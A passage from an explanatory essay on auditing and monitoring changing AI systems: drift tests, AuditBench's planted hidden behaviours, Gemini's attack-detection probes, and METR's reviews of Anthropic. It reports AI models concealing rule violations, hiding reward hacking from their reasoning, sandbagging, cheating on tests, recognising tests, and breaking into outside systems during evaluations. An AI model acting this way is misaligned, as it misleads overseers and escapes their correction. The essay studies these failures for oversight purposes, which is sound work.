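A self-learning system collects feedback to improve, and its owner may want to use the same feedback for monitoring. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, tried this with forecasting models for data such as electricity use, traffic and weather. Each model corrected itself as new results came in, and the researchers applied a betting test to the same errors. The test's guarantee requires the errors to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order is equally likely.

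The errors were not exchangeable because each forecast covered the next 96 time steps, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 outcomes. One unusual hour could affect many errors in a row, which the test treated as separate evidence. In a simulation with no changes, the test raised a false alarm in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when outcomes did not overlap, and in 58 or 59 when they did. On the real data, which the researchers had not altered, all 135 runs raised at least one alarm, though some of those alarms may have reflected real changes.

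The hospital's test could fail in a similar way. If a faulty scanner spoils eight images in a row, those failures multiply the sceptic's stake by more than 25, which can be enough on its own to trigger an alarm. The hospital would be right to investigate the scanner, but it would have little evidence that the software fails on more than 1% of scans in general. It could reduce the problem by counting linked failures as one.

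Learning can also make a change in the world harder to detect. Han and colleagues found that their self-correcting models adjusted to a lasting shift within 96 steps, after which their errors no longer clearly showed it, while the errors of the original frozen models stayed high. If a system really has adapted, its owner may not need an alarm about its accuracy but would probably still want to know that the world has changed.

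With feedback that would be available in real use, the self-correcting models were less accurate than the frozen ones in 29 of 30 comparisons. Some automatic responses to alarms also acted too often on clean data. The results come from one main design of self-correcting model, so other designs may do better. But they support a simple precaution of running the original checkpoint alongside the changing system on the same inputs and comparing their errors.

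### From measurements to audits

Practitioners report many of the same difficulties. Rao and colleagues held three online workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers for NIST's report on monitoring, AI 800-4, published in March 2026. The workshops had 33, 26 and 157 participants, from government, companies, universities and civil society. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments and passages from the papers by theme.

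Participants said they lacked good labelled data, agreed baselines and thresholds for action, and trusted standards for monitoring methods. Some did not know what to do after finding an anomaly. User surveys helped little because people tend to ignore them unless they are unhappy. One participant asked about the frequency of monitoring, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Another asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention would affect the measurement of drift, a problem close to the one Han and colleagues later studied.

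The NIST report lists problems but doesn't measure how common they are or test solutions. The organisers worked from notes because they did not record the workshops. Still, the list suggests that many organisations could not yet run even the hospital's simple test, because they have not agreed on a limit or found a way to label cases.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) proposes building audits around such limits. An auditor would turn each requirement into a measurable constraint, estimate the risk that the system is violating it, and repeat the estimate as the system changes. If the risk became too high, someone would intervene. The work is a position paper with no experiments. The proposal would need methods such as the statistical tests described above.

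The hardest part may be choosing the constraint. Vadlamani and colleagues use the dispute over COMPAS as an example. The news organisation ProPublica found that the system's false alarms fell more heavily on Black defendants. The developer replied that the scores were equally well calibrated across groups, meaning that a given score went with a similar rate of reoffending in each group. The two sides were testing different definitions of fairness, so more data would not have settled the dispute. Some rules are precise enough to test, such as the American four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that safety has no comparable definition.

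Measurement can verify whether a changing system has stayed within a definite limit if there are enough labels, but only after a delay. Small breaches take days to detect at the hospital and could take years to detect in lending. Measurement doesn't predict the next error, as Matthias pointed out, and it doesn't explain earlier ones either. After an alarm, the hospital knows that the software has been failing too often, but someone still has to replay the scans or inspect the checkpoints to find out why.

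Vadlamani and colleagues would use audit results to guide the next update and count the audit as a success if the updated model then passed. This is sensible if developers repair the underlying fault, but if they train against the same measurements for long enough, they may produce a model that passes the audit without being any better. Participants at the NIST workshops raised this danger, citing Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people use it as a target. An auditor can guard against it by hiding some labelled cases from both the developers and the learning process, and by replacing them regularly.

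## What internal inspection and written reasoning have revealed

A model can pass every test in an audit and still have a fault that nobody thought to test for. To learn whether auditors can find such faults, researchers train one into a model on purpose and ask people who don't know what it is to look for it. The researchers can score the auditors because they know what the fault is, which they couldn't do with accidental faults, since nobody has a complete list of those.

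### Searching for a planted objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced this kind of audit in 2025. They planted the objective using an exploitable *reward model*, the program that scores a model's answers during training, according to *Spilling the Beans* (2025), a paper on teaching models to report their own objectives. If a reward model wrongly gives high scores to certain bad answers, the model in training can learn to produce them. The model that added chocolate to recipes had learned to exploit these errors. Marks and colleagues then trained their model to conceal its objective and gave it to four teams. Three found the objective, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues in *AuditBench* (2026).

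Three of the four teams succeeded, which is some evidence that people can sometimes find out what a network has learned. But four teams and one model are a small sample, and the result is compatible with a long-run success rate on the same task of anywhere from about 20% to 99%. Auditors did less well in a later exercise by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, where black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

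Exercises with human teams are also hard to repeat, because auditors who have learned the answer cannot take part again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor, which can start afresh each time. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. Some were obvious, such as flattering every user, while others appeared only in certain situations. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and another slightly favoured Russia's interests when it discussed policy.

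The researchers taught each behaviour to some models with thousands of example conversations and to others with 40,000 invented documents that described the model behaving that way. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. The milder training used example answers that didn't reveal it, and the harsher training also penalised confessions. Combining the fourteen behaviours with the two ways of teaching and two ways of concealing them produced 56 models.

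The investigating agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. In each run it questioned one of the 56 models, wrote about 25,000 tokens, and finished with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. The run succeeded if any guess was right. Each tool had sixteen runs on each model, for a total of 896.

| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | How it works | Runs that found the behaviour |
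|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The agent sends messages and instructions | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper | The model continues plain text, outside the format of a chat | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper | The model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | The agent writes the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, without a helper | The agent has to think of its own prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
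| Summaries of automated test conversations | A program called Petri holds the conversations beforehand | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool alters the model's activations to make its answers more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internal activity. They probably work because the training against confessions mostly covered the model's chat replies, and these tools put the model in a different situation. The helper, a second language model that writes many varied prompts, made a large difference. Without a helper, agents that had text completion did not use it at all in two thirds of their runs.

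Tools that read or alter activations did worse. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessions, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models with the harsher training, agents with internal tools did three or four percentage points worse than agents with chat alone. Sparse autoencoders helped little on average with any type of model.

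Internal tools did help in some cases. One model was sceptical about regulating AI, but only when a user asked about a specific law. In the easiest version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features for regulation and criticism of government suggested what to ask about. With another internal tool, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, the agent succeeded in 14 runs. It succeeded in 15 runs with prefilling and 15 with text completion, using a helper in each case.

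An agent can also have the right evidence and draw the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. By contrast, models altered by honesty steering often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agents spent their time investigating them.

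These results show that an auditor should not assume white-box access will help more than good questions. They don't show that inspecting a network's internals is useless, because they measure how a fairly weak agent performed with a tool. A person with several weeks might have worked out what the programming features meant. Good questions may also require special access, since not every provider lets outsiders write the start of a reply or use a model without its chat format.

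The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. Julian Minder and colleagues found that the kind of narrow training used to plant them changes a small, readable part of a model's activity. An agent given the activations from before and after training inferred the subject of the training much more accurately than agents that could only ask questions. None of the tools in *AuditBench* compared activations in this way. A bank that saves a checkpoint every night could do so after every update, so the benchmark may underestimate what the bank's auditor could find.

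### An audit before release

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's activations into short descriptions, in Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In some cases, the descriptions indicated that the model was treating a conversation as a test, although it had not said so in writing. The researchers checked this finding with other methods. An auditor who had read only the model's outputs would have missed it and might have trusted the test results too much.

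They also had an auditing agent use the tool to investigate a deliberately misaligned model. The agent did better than agents using the other tools they tried, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. This looks more promising than the results for internal tools in *AuditBench*, but the tool's developers also ran the test, and *AuditBench* did not include the tool.

### Probes in a product that people use

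Google has put a simpler method of internal inspection into its Gemini service. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. A second language model could check every request instead, but that might double the cost of the service. A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model because it uses activations that Gemini has already computed to answer the user.

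The researchers developed the probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly using short prompts, and tested them on several kinds of prompt that differed from the training examples. The table compares a plain probe, which averages its score over all tokens, with the design they chose for further experiments and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself reading the text.

| Test | Plain probe | Chosen probe | Language model reading the text |
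|---|---|---|---|
| Short attack requests missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests inside very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that gradually turn into attacks missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on ordinary very long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| False alarms on harmless short questions about security | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

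The plain probe failed on long prompts because of the averaging. Suppose a harmful request takes up 100 tokens, each of which scores 5, and every harmless token scores −1. On its own, the request gets an average of 5. If somebody puts it in a prompt of 900,000 tokens along with a large amount of code, the average becomes

$$\frac{100 \times 5 - 899{,}900 \times 1}{900{,}000} \approx -0.999,$$

which is almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

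The chosen probe instead takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest result. In the example, the harmful request still scores 5. But a long prompt also contains many more harmless runs that could score too high by chance, just as repeated looks at the data gave the hospital more chances of a false alarm. If one harmless run in a million scores too high, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has about a 0.1% chance of triggering the probe, and one of 900,000 tokens has about a 59% chance. One design that Kramár and colleagues tried, which used the highest single-token scores, missed none of the attacks in long prompts but raised false alarms on 44% of the ordinary ones.

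Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked fairly well, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

Even a low rate of false alarms is a problem for a service with many users. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, then out of a million short requests the chosen probe would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks and raise about 7,000 false alarms. Google's researchers therefore recommend letting the probe decide the clear cases and sending the uncertain ones to a language model. In their tests, sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer errors than either method alone. A cheaper combination also made fewer errors than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error were wide, so the improvement in accuracy is less certain than the saving.

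These are some of the best figures available for internal monitoring at the scale of a real product, and the work informed the probes that Google now uses. However, they only cover how well the probes classify what a user is asking for. The study did not test whether the probes could detect that Gemini itself was about to do something wrong. It also varied only the prompts and kept the model the same. A bank that put a probe on a network that learns every night would have to deal with changes in both the inputs and the network at once.

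According to Lindsey, Anthropic also runs monitors in production based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This is consistent with the false claims in the descriptions that natural language autoencoders produce. Staff can use such a monitor to choose which conversations to review, provided that something else prevents harm when the monitor is wrong. Users and models can also sometimes evade monitors that read either activations or text.

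### Reading what the model writes

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. People can read this text without special tools, and it sometimes contains important information missing from the answer. A forum post, *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, describes an agent that its author built from an official tutorial. When a tool returned something unexpected, the agent broke an explicit rule in its instructions and did not tell the user. Its written reasoning mentioned the rule, a way of following it, and the decision to conceal the violation. This is a single case, but an auditor could have found the concealment from a log of the reasoning and would have missed it with only the final answer.

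Researchers often use hints to test how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that affected its answer. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model changes its answer to C, the hint probably caused the change, so a faithful account of its reasoning should mention the hint.

*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews several such experiments. In one, Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. An auditor who tested it with only one kind of hint would therefore misjudge how complete its written reasoning was.

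The low figure may exaggerate the problem, because a model given a hint that points to the right answer might have found that answer anyway, leaving little to report. But an auditor could still have good reason to care about helpful hints. For example, if a programming assistant copies the expected test results from a file, its owner would want to know.

Another method is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Researchers working with Claude models cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If a model gives the same answer after researchers insert a serious error in the middle of its reasoning, the written reasoning probably didn't lead to the answer. *Lie to Me* concludes from the earlier work that faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as on the model.

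Models can give unfaithful reasoning even when the prompt contains no hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies in answers to standard questions. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether the second is longer than the first. Both arguments might sound reasonable, but at least one must be wrong, and a factor missing from the written reasoning may have favoured "yes". The paper found that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

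### How much the reasoning lets people see

An auditor needs a model's written reasoning to reveal enough for her to notice misconduct, even if it isn't a complete account of how the model reached its answer. Researchers call this quality *monitorability*, and *Lie to Me* describes a study that found it varied sharply between families of models. Reasoning that contains only true statements can still be hard to monitor if it omits an important factor. For example, if the bank's assistant correctly analyzed an applicant's debts but didn't mention that her address had also counted against her, the auditor would miss the discrimination.

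Monitorability can also get worse from one release to the next. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey gives Claude Mythos 5.2 as Anthropic's own example of a model that can solve more problems without writing out the steps. A company that has checked how much one model's reasoning reveals therefore can't assume the result holds for its successor.

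Developers may not learn about such a change until someone invents a way to measure it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) discusses CoTControl, a test of how far a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model, but nobody knew this at its release because the test did not yet exist. Saved checkpoints let researchers run new tests on old models. An operator who had overwritten the model with a newer version could not find out what they had missed.

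### An accidental penalty

In October 2026, Google described a small training run that made a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. The run did not contribute to any production model. It penalized *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. By mistake, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng, found that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. Someone who monitored only those words would have thought the penalty was working. When the model took a shortcut, it did not mention it in 11.2% of cases at the start of training and 36.4% by the end.

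If the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and the 26% rise in suspicious features means it later took 1,260, then the number it didn't mention would have risen from 112 to about 459. The number it did mention would have fallen by only 10%, from 888 to about 801. Hacking words fell much more, by 61%, perhaps because the model still mentioned many shortcuts but in fewer or milder words. The calculation is rough, since Google's figures count different things.

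A small example shows why training produced this result. Suppose a shortcut always earns 1 point, an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average, and the scoring program subtracts 0.5 if the reasoning mentions a shortcut.

| What the model does | Average score without the penalty | Average score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 1 | 0.5 |
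| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 1 | 1 |

Before the penalty, training does not favor hiding a shortcut. Once the penalty is added, a model that takes a shortcut scores half a point more if it doesn't mention it. The penalty also makes an honest attempt score higher than an open shortcut, so the developers might see some improvement at first. But an unmentioned shortcut scores highest, and continued training will tend to produce it. This doesn't require a plan to deceive anyone, because the model only has to repeat whatever scores well, as with Composer's clarifying questions.

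The penalty also makes an answer that mentions no shortcut less reassuring. Suppose 10% of answers involve a shortcut, and answers without a shortcut never mention one. If the model fails to mention 11.2% of its shortcuts, about 1.2% of the answers that mention no shortcut contain one. If it fails to mention 36.4%, 3.9% do. Such an answer is then about three times as likely to contain a shortcut, but an auditor can't tell this from reading it.

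Google compared this run with a similar one in which the scoring program no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that second run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. But it was one small run, so the size of the effect may be quite different in a large model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

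That rule may be harder to follow for a system that learns from its users. Suppose a coding assistant writes in its visible reasoning that it will skip a difficult test. An annoyed programmer rejects the edit, and the next update makes that behaviour less likely. If another programmer accepts the same edit because the reasoning does not mention the skipped test, the update rewards the omission. The users' reactions would have the same effect as training on the reasoning, even though no one at the company decided to do so. An operator could avoid some of this by hiding the reasoning from users while keeping it for auditors, but users would then lose a useful warning.

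*Spilling the Beans* proposes training a model to report its hidden objectives, so that an auditor could question it without seeing its activations or training data. The paper cites earlier work in which models trained to write insecure code could report that their code was insecure, and other work in which training models to mention hints also made them more likely to mention reward hacking. An auditor would still have to check each report, because models steered toward honesty in *AuditBench* readily reported faults they did not have.

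### Frozen, updated and still learning

The evidence is much stronger for models that stay the same than for models that keep changing.

| State of the model during the study | Evidence | What people learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | The four-team audit; *AuditBench*; the audit of Claude Opus 4.6; Gemini's probes; tests with hints | Find some hidden habits, explain some outputs, and detect one kind of request with a known error rate |
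| Updated, with versions to compare | Minder and colleagues' comparison before and after training; reports on successive OpenAI and Anthropic models; Google's accidental penalty | Infer what some training was about, and measure how much less the reasoning revealed afterwards |
| Learning continuously from live use | None of these studies | Not tested |

The last row matters most for Matthias's argument. Google's accidental penalty comes closest to it, because the researchers followed a model while its parameters were changing. But that model was learning from a fixed scoring program, not from people whose behaviour was also changing. Cursor's staff traced Composer's two unwanted habits by studying its rewards and behaviour, not its activations, so it is still uncertain whether anyone could keep interpreting the activations of a large network whose weights change every few hours.

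Researchers could test this by extending the method of *AuditBench*. They would run many copies of a small open model as coding assistants for simulated users, whose feedback would gradually teach each copy one randomly chosen unwanted habit. Once the habit reached an agreed strength, the researchers would freeze half the copies and let the others keep learning from changing feedback. They would also include copies with no planted habit to measure how often the auditors raised false alarms.

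The auditors would not know which habit to look for, and those with a learning copy would receive every new checkpoint. Some would use internal tools fitted to the first checkpoint, and others would refit their tools after each update. A third group would have only the model's outputs and written reasoning. The researchers could then score the three kinds of understanding separately:

- To test prediction, auditors would forecast how the next version would respond to a set of new requests.
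- To test explanation, they would name the habit and its cause, and show that changing the activity they had identified also changed the behaviour.
- To test verification, they would report when the habit became more frequent than an agreed limit, and the researchers would measure false alarms and delay.

Four teams would be far too few. If auditors found the habit in 75% of frozen copies and 50% of learning ones, an experiment would need about 58 copies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Using human teams for that many audits of every set of tools would cost too much, but AI agents could do most of them, with people checking a sample.

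If the auditors did about as well on the learning copies as on the frozen ones, Matthias's claim that constant change prevents people from checking a system would look wrong, at least for models of that size. If only the tools fitted to the first checkpoint failed, the problem would be maintenance, and operators could estimate how much work it takes to refit the tools. His claim would get the most support if refitted tools worked on the frozen copies but not on the learning ones, even when the auditors had plenty of time.

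A version that takes less work might use real data. If Cursor has kept the checkpoints from before its staff noticed that Composer was avoiding risky edits by asking questions, it could give them to auditors who don't know about this habit. The auditors would examine them in order, and Cursor could see whether they found the habit earlier than its own monitoring did.

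## What outside auditors can see and what their audits have found

Cursor could give its old checkpoints to outside auditors, but nobody can make it. Outsiders usually see only what a company agrees to show them, which limits what they can find. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full account of the problem. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading AI models had done little more than send inputs and read the outputs.

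### What each level of access can show

Between black-box and white-box access lies *grey-box access*, in which an auditor sees some internal information, such as the activations at one layer. Casper and colleagues add two more kinds. With *de facto white-box access*, the auditor can run any analysis she likes through a remote connection but cannot copy the parameters. With *outside-the-box access*, she can examine how the company built and uses the system, including its data, code and internal test results. For the bank's loan network, the differences might look like this:

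| Access | What the auditor could establish | What she could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Two applications that differ only in postcode get different scores | A fault that appears only for inputs she doesn't try |
| Grey-box | One layer contains the applicant's ethnic group | Whether the network uses that information |
| White-box, or de facto white-box | Altering that information reverses some refusals | Whether the bank knew |
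| Outside-the-box | The bank's own tests had found the problem before release | Faults that left no trace in the files |

A black-box auditor can prove that a fault exists by producing an example, but cannot prove that there are no others. Suppose someone has planted examples in the training data that make the network approve any application containing a secret six-character code of letters and digits. There are about 2.2 billion possible codes, so an auditor trying one every second would need 69 years to test them all. If she could search the training data, she might find the planted examples in an afternoon.

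White-box access also makes some searches much faster. An auditor may want to know whether a tiny change to an X-ray could make the software miss a tumour. If the image has a million pixels, she needs about a million black-box queries to learn how each one affects the result. With white-box access, she can calculate the *gradient*, which gives the effect of a small change in every pixel at once and takes about as much computation as a few ordinary runs. Casper and colleagues describe many black-box attacks as slow ways to estimate this gradient. Outsiders can partly make up for the lack of white-box access by developing attacks on open models and then trying them on closed ones. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on closed chatbots this way.

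An auditor who can retrain a copy of a model can also look for abilities that the developer trained it not to show. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers undid almost all of a language model's safety training by retraining it on a small number of harmful examples. Such a check matters most if customers can retrain the model or thieves could steal it.

Internal access can sometimes provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues describe a chatbot that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor could find no flattery in thousands of conversations and still not know whether it would appear in the next one. If no classifier could predict from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, the auditor would have better reason to think the model wasn't adjusting its answers. However, the classifiers might also fail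 because the model stores the information in a form they can't detect.

Later work makes a stronger case for black-box tests than that paper's title might suggest. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats them as the minimum for an informative audit because they provide evidence about the actual system. They also work on any type of model, so an auditor can repeat them after an update without refitting anything. In the experiments with planted faults, too, the most successful tools were better ways of querying the model.

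Black-box results can still mislead if the system can detect a test. Vadlamani and colleagues mention Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran their emissions controls fully during official tests and much less on the road. A language model that detects a test could also behave differently during it, even if nobody planned this.

### Why companies limit access

Companies worry that auditors will leak trade secrets or the model itself, which criminals could then misuse. The bank has another reason to limit access, because its decision log contains information about its customers' finances. Casper and colleagues also point to less respectable motives, since a thorough audit may reveal poor performance or careless management and expose the company to lawsuits. While lobbying the EU in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code,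 which Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

They argue that companies can manage the security risk. Auditors could work through a remote connection or in a secure room at the company, under confidentiality terms like those financial auditors sign. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities. Remote access would need careful design, because an auditor who could request enough intermediate calculations might be able to reconstruct the parameters. But companies already trust their own employees with the same secrets, even though rivals regularly try to hire them.

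### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The best-documented case of an outsider gaining access in stages is that of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR has reviewed several reports by Anthropic on whether Anthropic's models could cause a catastrophe. For the first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff.

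Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and reviewed by METR in October, was longer and more formal. It argues in a series of numbered claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through *misalignment*, meaning that they act on aims their developers did not intend. One claim is that the models probably can't do much in secret. Another is that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour would probably have been noticed. Anthropic bases this on its experience with earlier models, on deliberately bad training runs, on how it trained the current models, and on its tests of them. Further claims concern monitoring and other safeguards. Anthropic also lists weaknesses in its case, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

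In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

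An example with invented numbers shows how METR could accept the conclusion but reject much of the argument. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw, and a 1% chance that a model with such a flaw could cause a catastrophe. The overall risk is then 0.1%. If a more capable successor raises the second figure to 20%, the overall risk rises to 2%, even if the chance of a flaw is still 10%. METR's agreement therefore gives little reassurance about later models.

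Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report, and these led METR's reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders who read only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much. The reviewers saw only the internal report and could not do their own investigation. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

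A weakness in an earlier review became apparent only later. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, although it considered several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak. According to the review's appendix on evidence (METR, 2026), METR had seen five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

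Anthropic later discovered an incident from January involving an early version of the same model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company had searched about 141,000 records of its cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which a model broke into a real outside system. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. In August, while collecting records to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth case in it. They then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as severe.

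The January incident happened in a test, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote about public use. But it shows that the absence of known incidents proves little when nobody has searched all the records. The company found the fourth case while preparing for an outside audit, which shows that such audits can help regardless of the auditor's skill.

### More access, and more to keep secret

METR's access has since grown. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that on 15 October Anthropic announced it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team. The METR staff also have company computers and workspace, much like the on-site arrangement that Casper and colleagues proposed. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, but it can redact confidential information.

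Two assessments from November show what METR could do with extensive access to private data. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from AI systems automating AI research had been low for the models of 15 July. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This disagreement is more specific than any in the lightweight review, and the company had less reason than an outsider to raise it.

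The companion study was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The same day, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence and to describe some of it in general terms. It also noted that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes the redactions a bigger problem because other experts cannot check which one is right.

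An auditor who sees more may therefore be able to publish a smaller share of it. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of a break-in by OpenAI's agents, thinks auditors should resist this as far as they can. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that AI companies' safety claims are too vague to verify, and that outside investigators should first produce and publish much more evidence. Other scientists could then form their own view of the risk and tell a competent auditor from an overly friendly one. She accepts that some secrecy is unavoidable, and METR did not publish the prompts it used in its own investigation.

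Her argument is persuasive for evidence about how models behave. It is harder to apply to details that would help a rival build a more capable model, because publishing them could increase the risk that the audit is about. For such details, a second auditor with the same access could check the first one's judgement without making anything public.

### Yearly audits of large platforms

METR reviews companies that invite it. The EU's Digital Services Act instead requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and the platform must publish the report. The first reports appeared in late 2024.

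Auditors check several duties that concern recommender systems. A platform must explain the main factors that determine what people see and offer at least one version that does not profile them. At least once a year, it must also assess whether its systems create serious risks, for example to children or elections.

An auditor can check the first two duties by reading the platform's terms and using the app. Instagram sends newly trained parameters to its computers every 15 seconds, or about two million times a year, but these updates are unlikely to change her findings, which do not depend on the parameters. A yearly opinion on these duties can therefore remain valid. The risk assessment can go out of date more easily, since a recommender could gradually learn to show teenagers more dieting videos after the auditor has left. The Act requires a new assessment before a platform introduces a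 feature likely to have a critical effect on such risks, but a model may keep changing through training without the platform introducing such a feature.

Parents therefore would not learn why the app showed their child a particular video, even from a favourable opinion. Outside researchers can investigate this by setting up test accounts or analysing public posts, if the platform lets them. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

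### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City requires a much narrower audit. Since July 2023, it has enforced a law that bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's, as under the four-fifths rule. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The employer has to publish a summary of the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio, so this law does not stop an employer from using a tool with a ratio of 0.75.

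Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, and reported in 2024 that only 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the required notice to applicants. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgement or weigh heavily in it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer whose audit gives a poor result has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply, and outsiders can't distinguish that employer from one that doesn't use such a tool.

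Official enforcement did little to clear this up. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but state auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in two years. Rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved, so a system that relies on their complaints was never likely to uncover many violations.

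### What the EU can now demand

The European Commission has had stronger powers over general-purpose models under the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. An auditor working for the Commission would therefore not need the company's invitation. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn, and can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

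The Commission has yet to show how it will use these powers. In October, The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that the Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, after both companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission could inspect a released model but might be unable to act on some of the most serious incidents so far, because those happened during tests.

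### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

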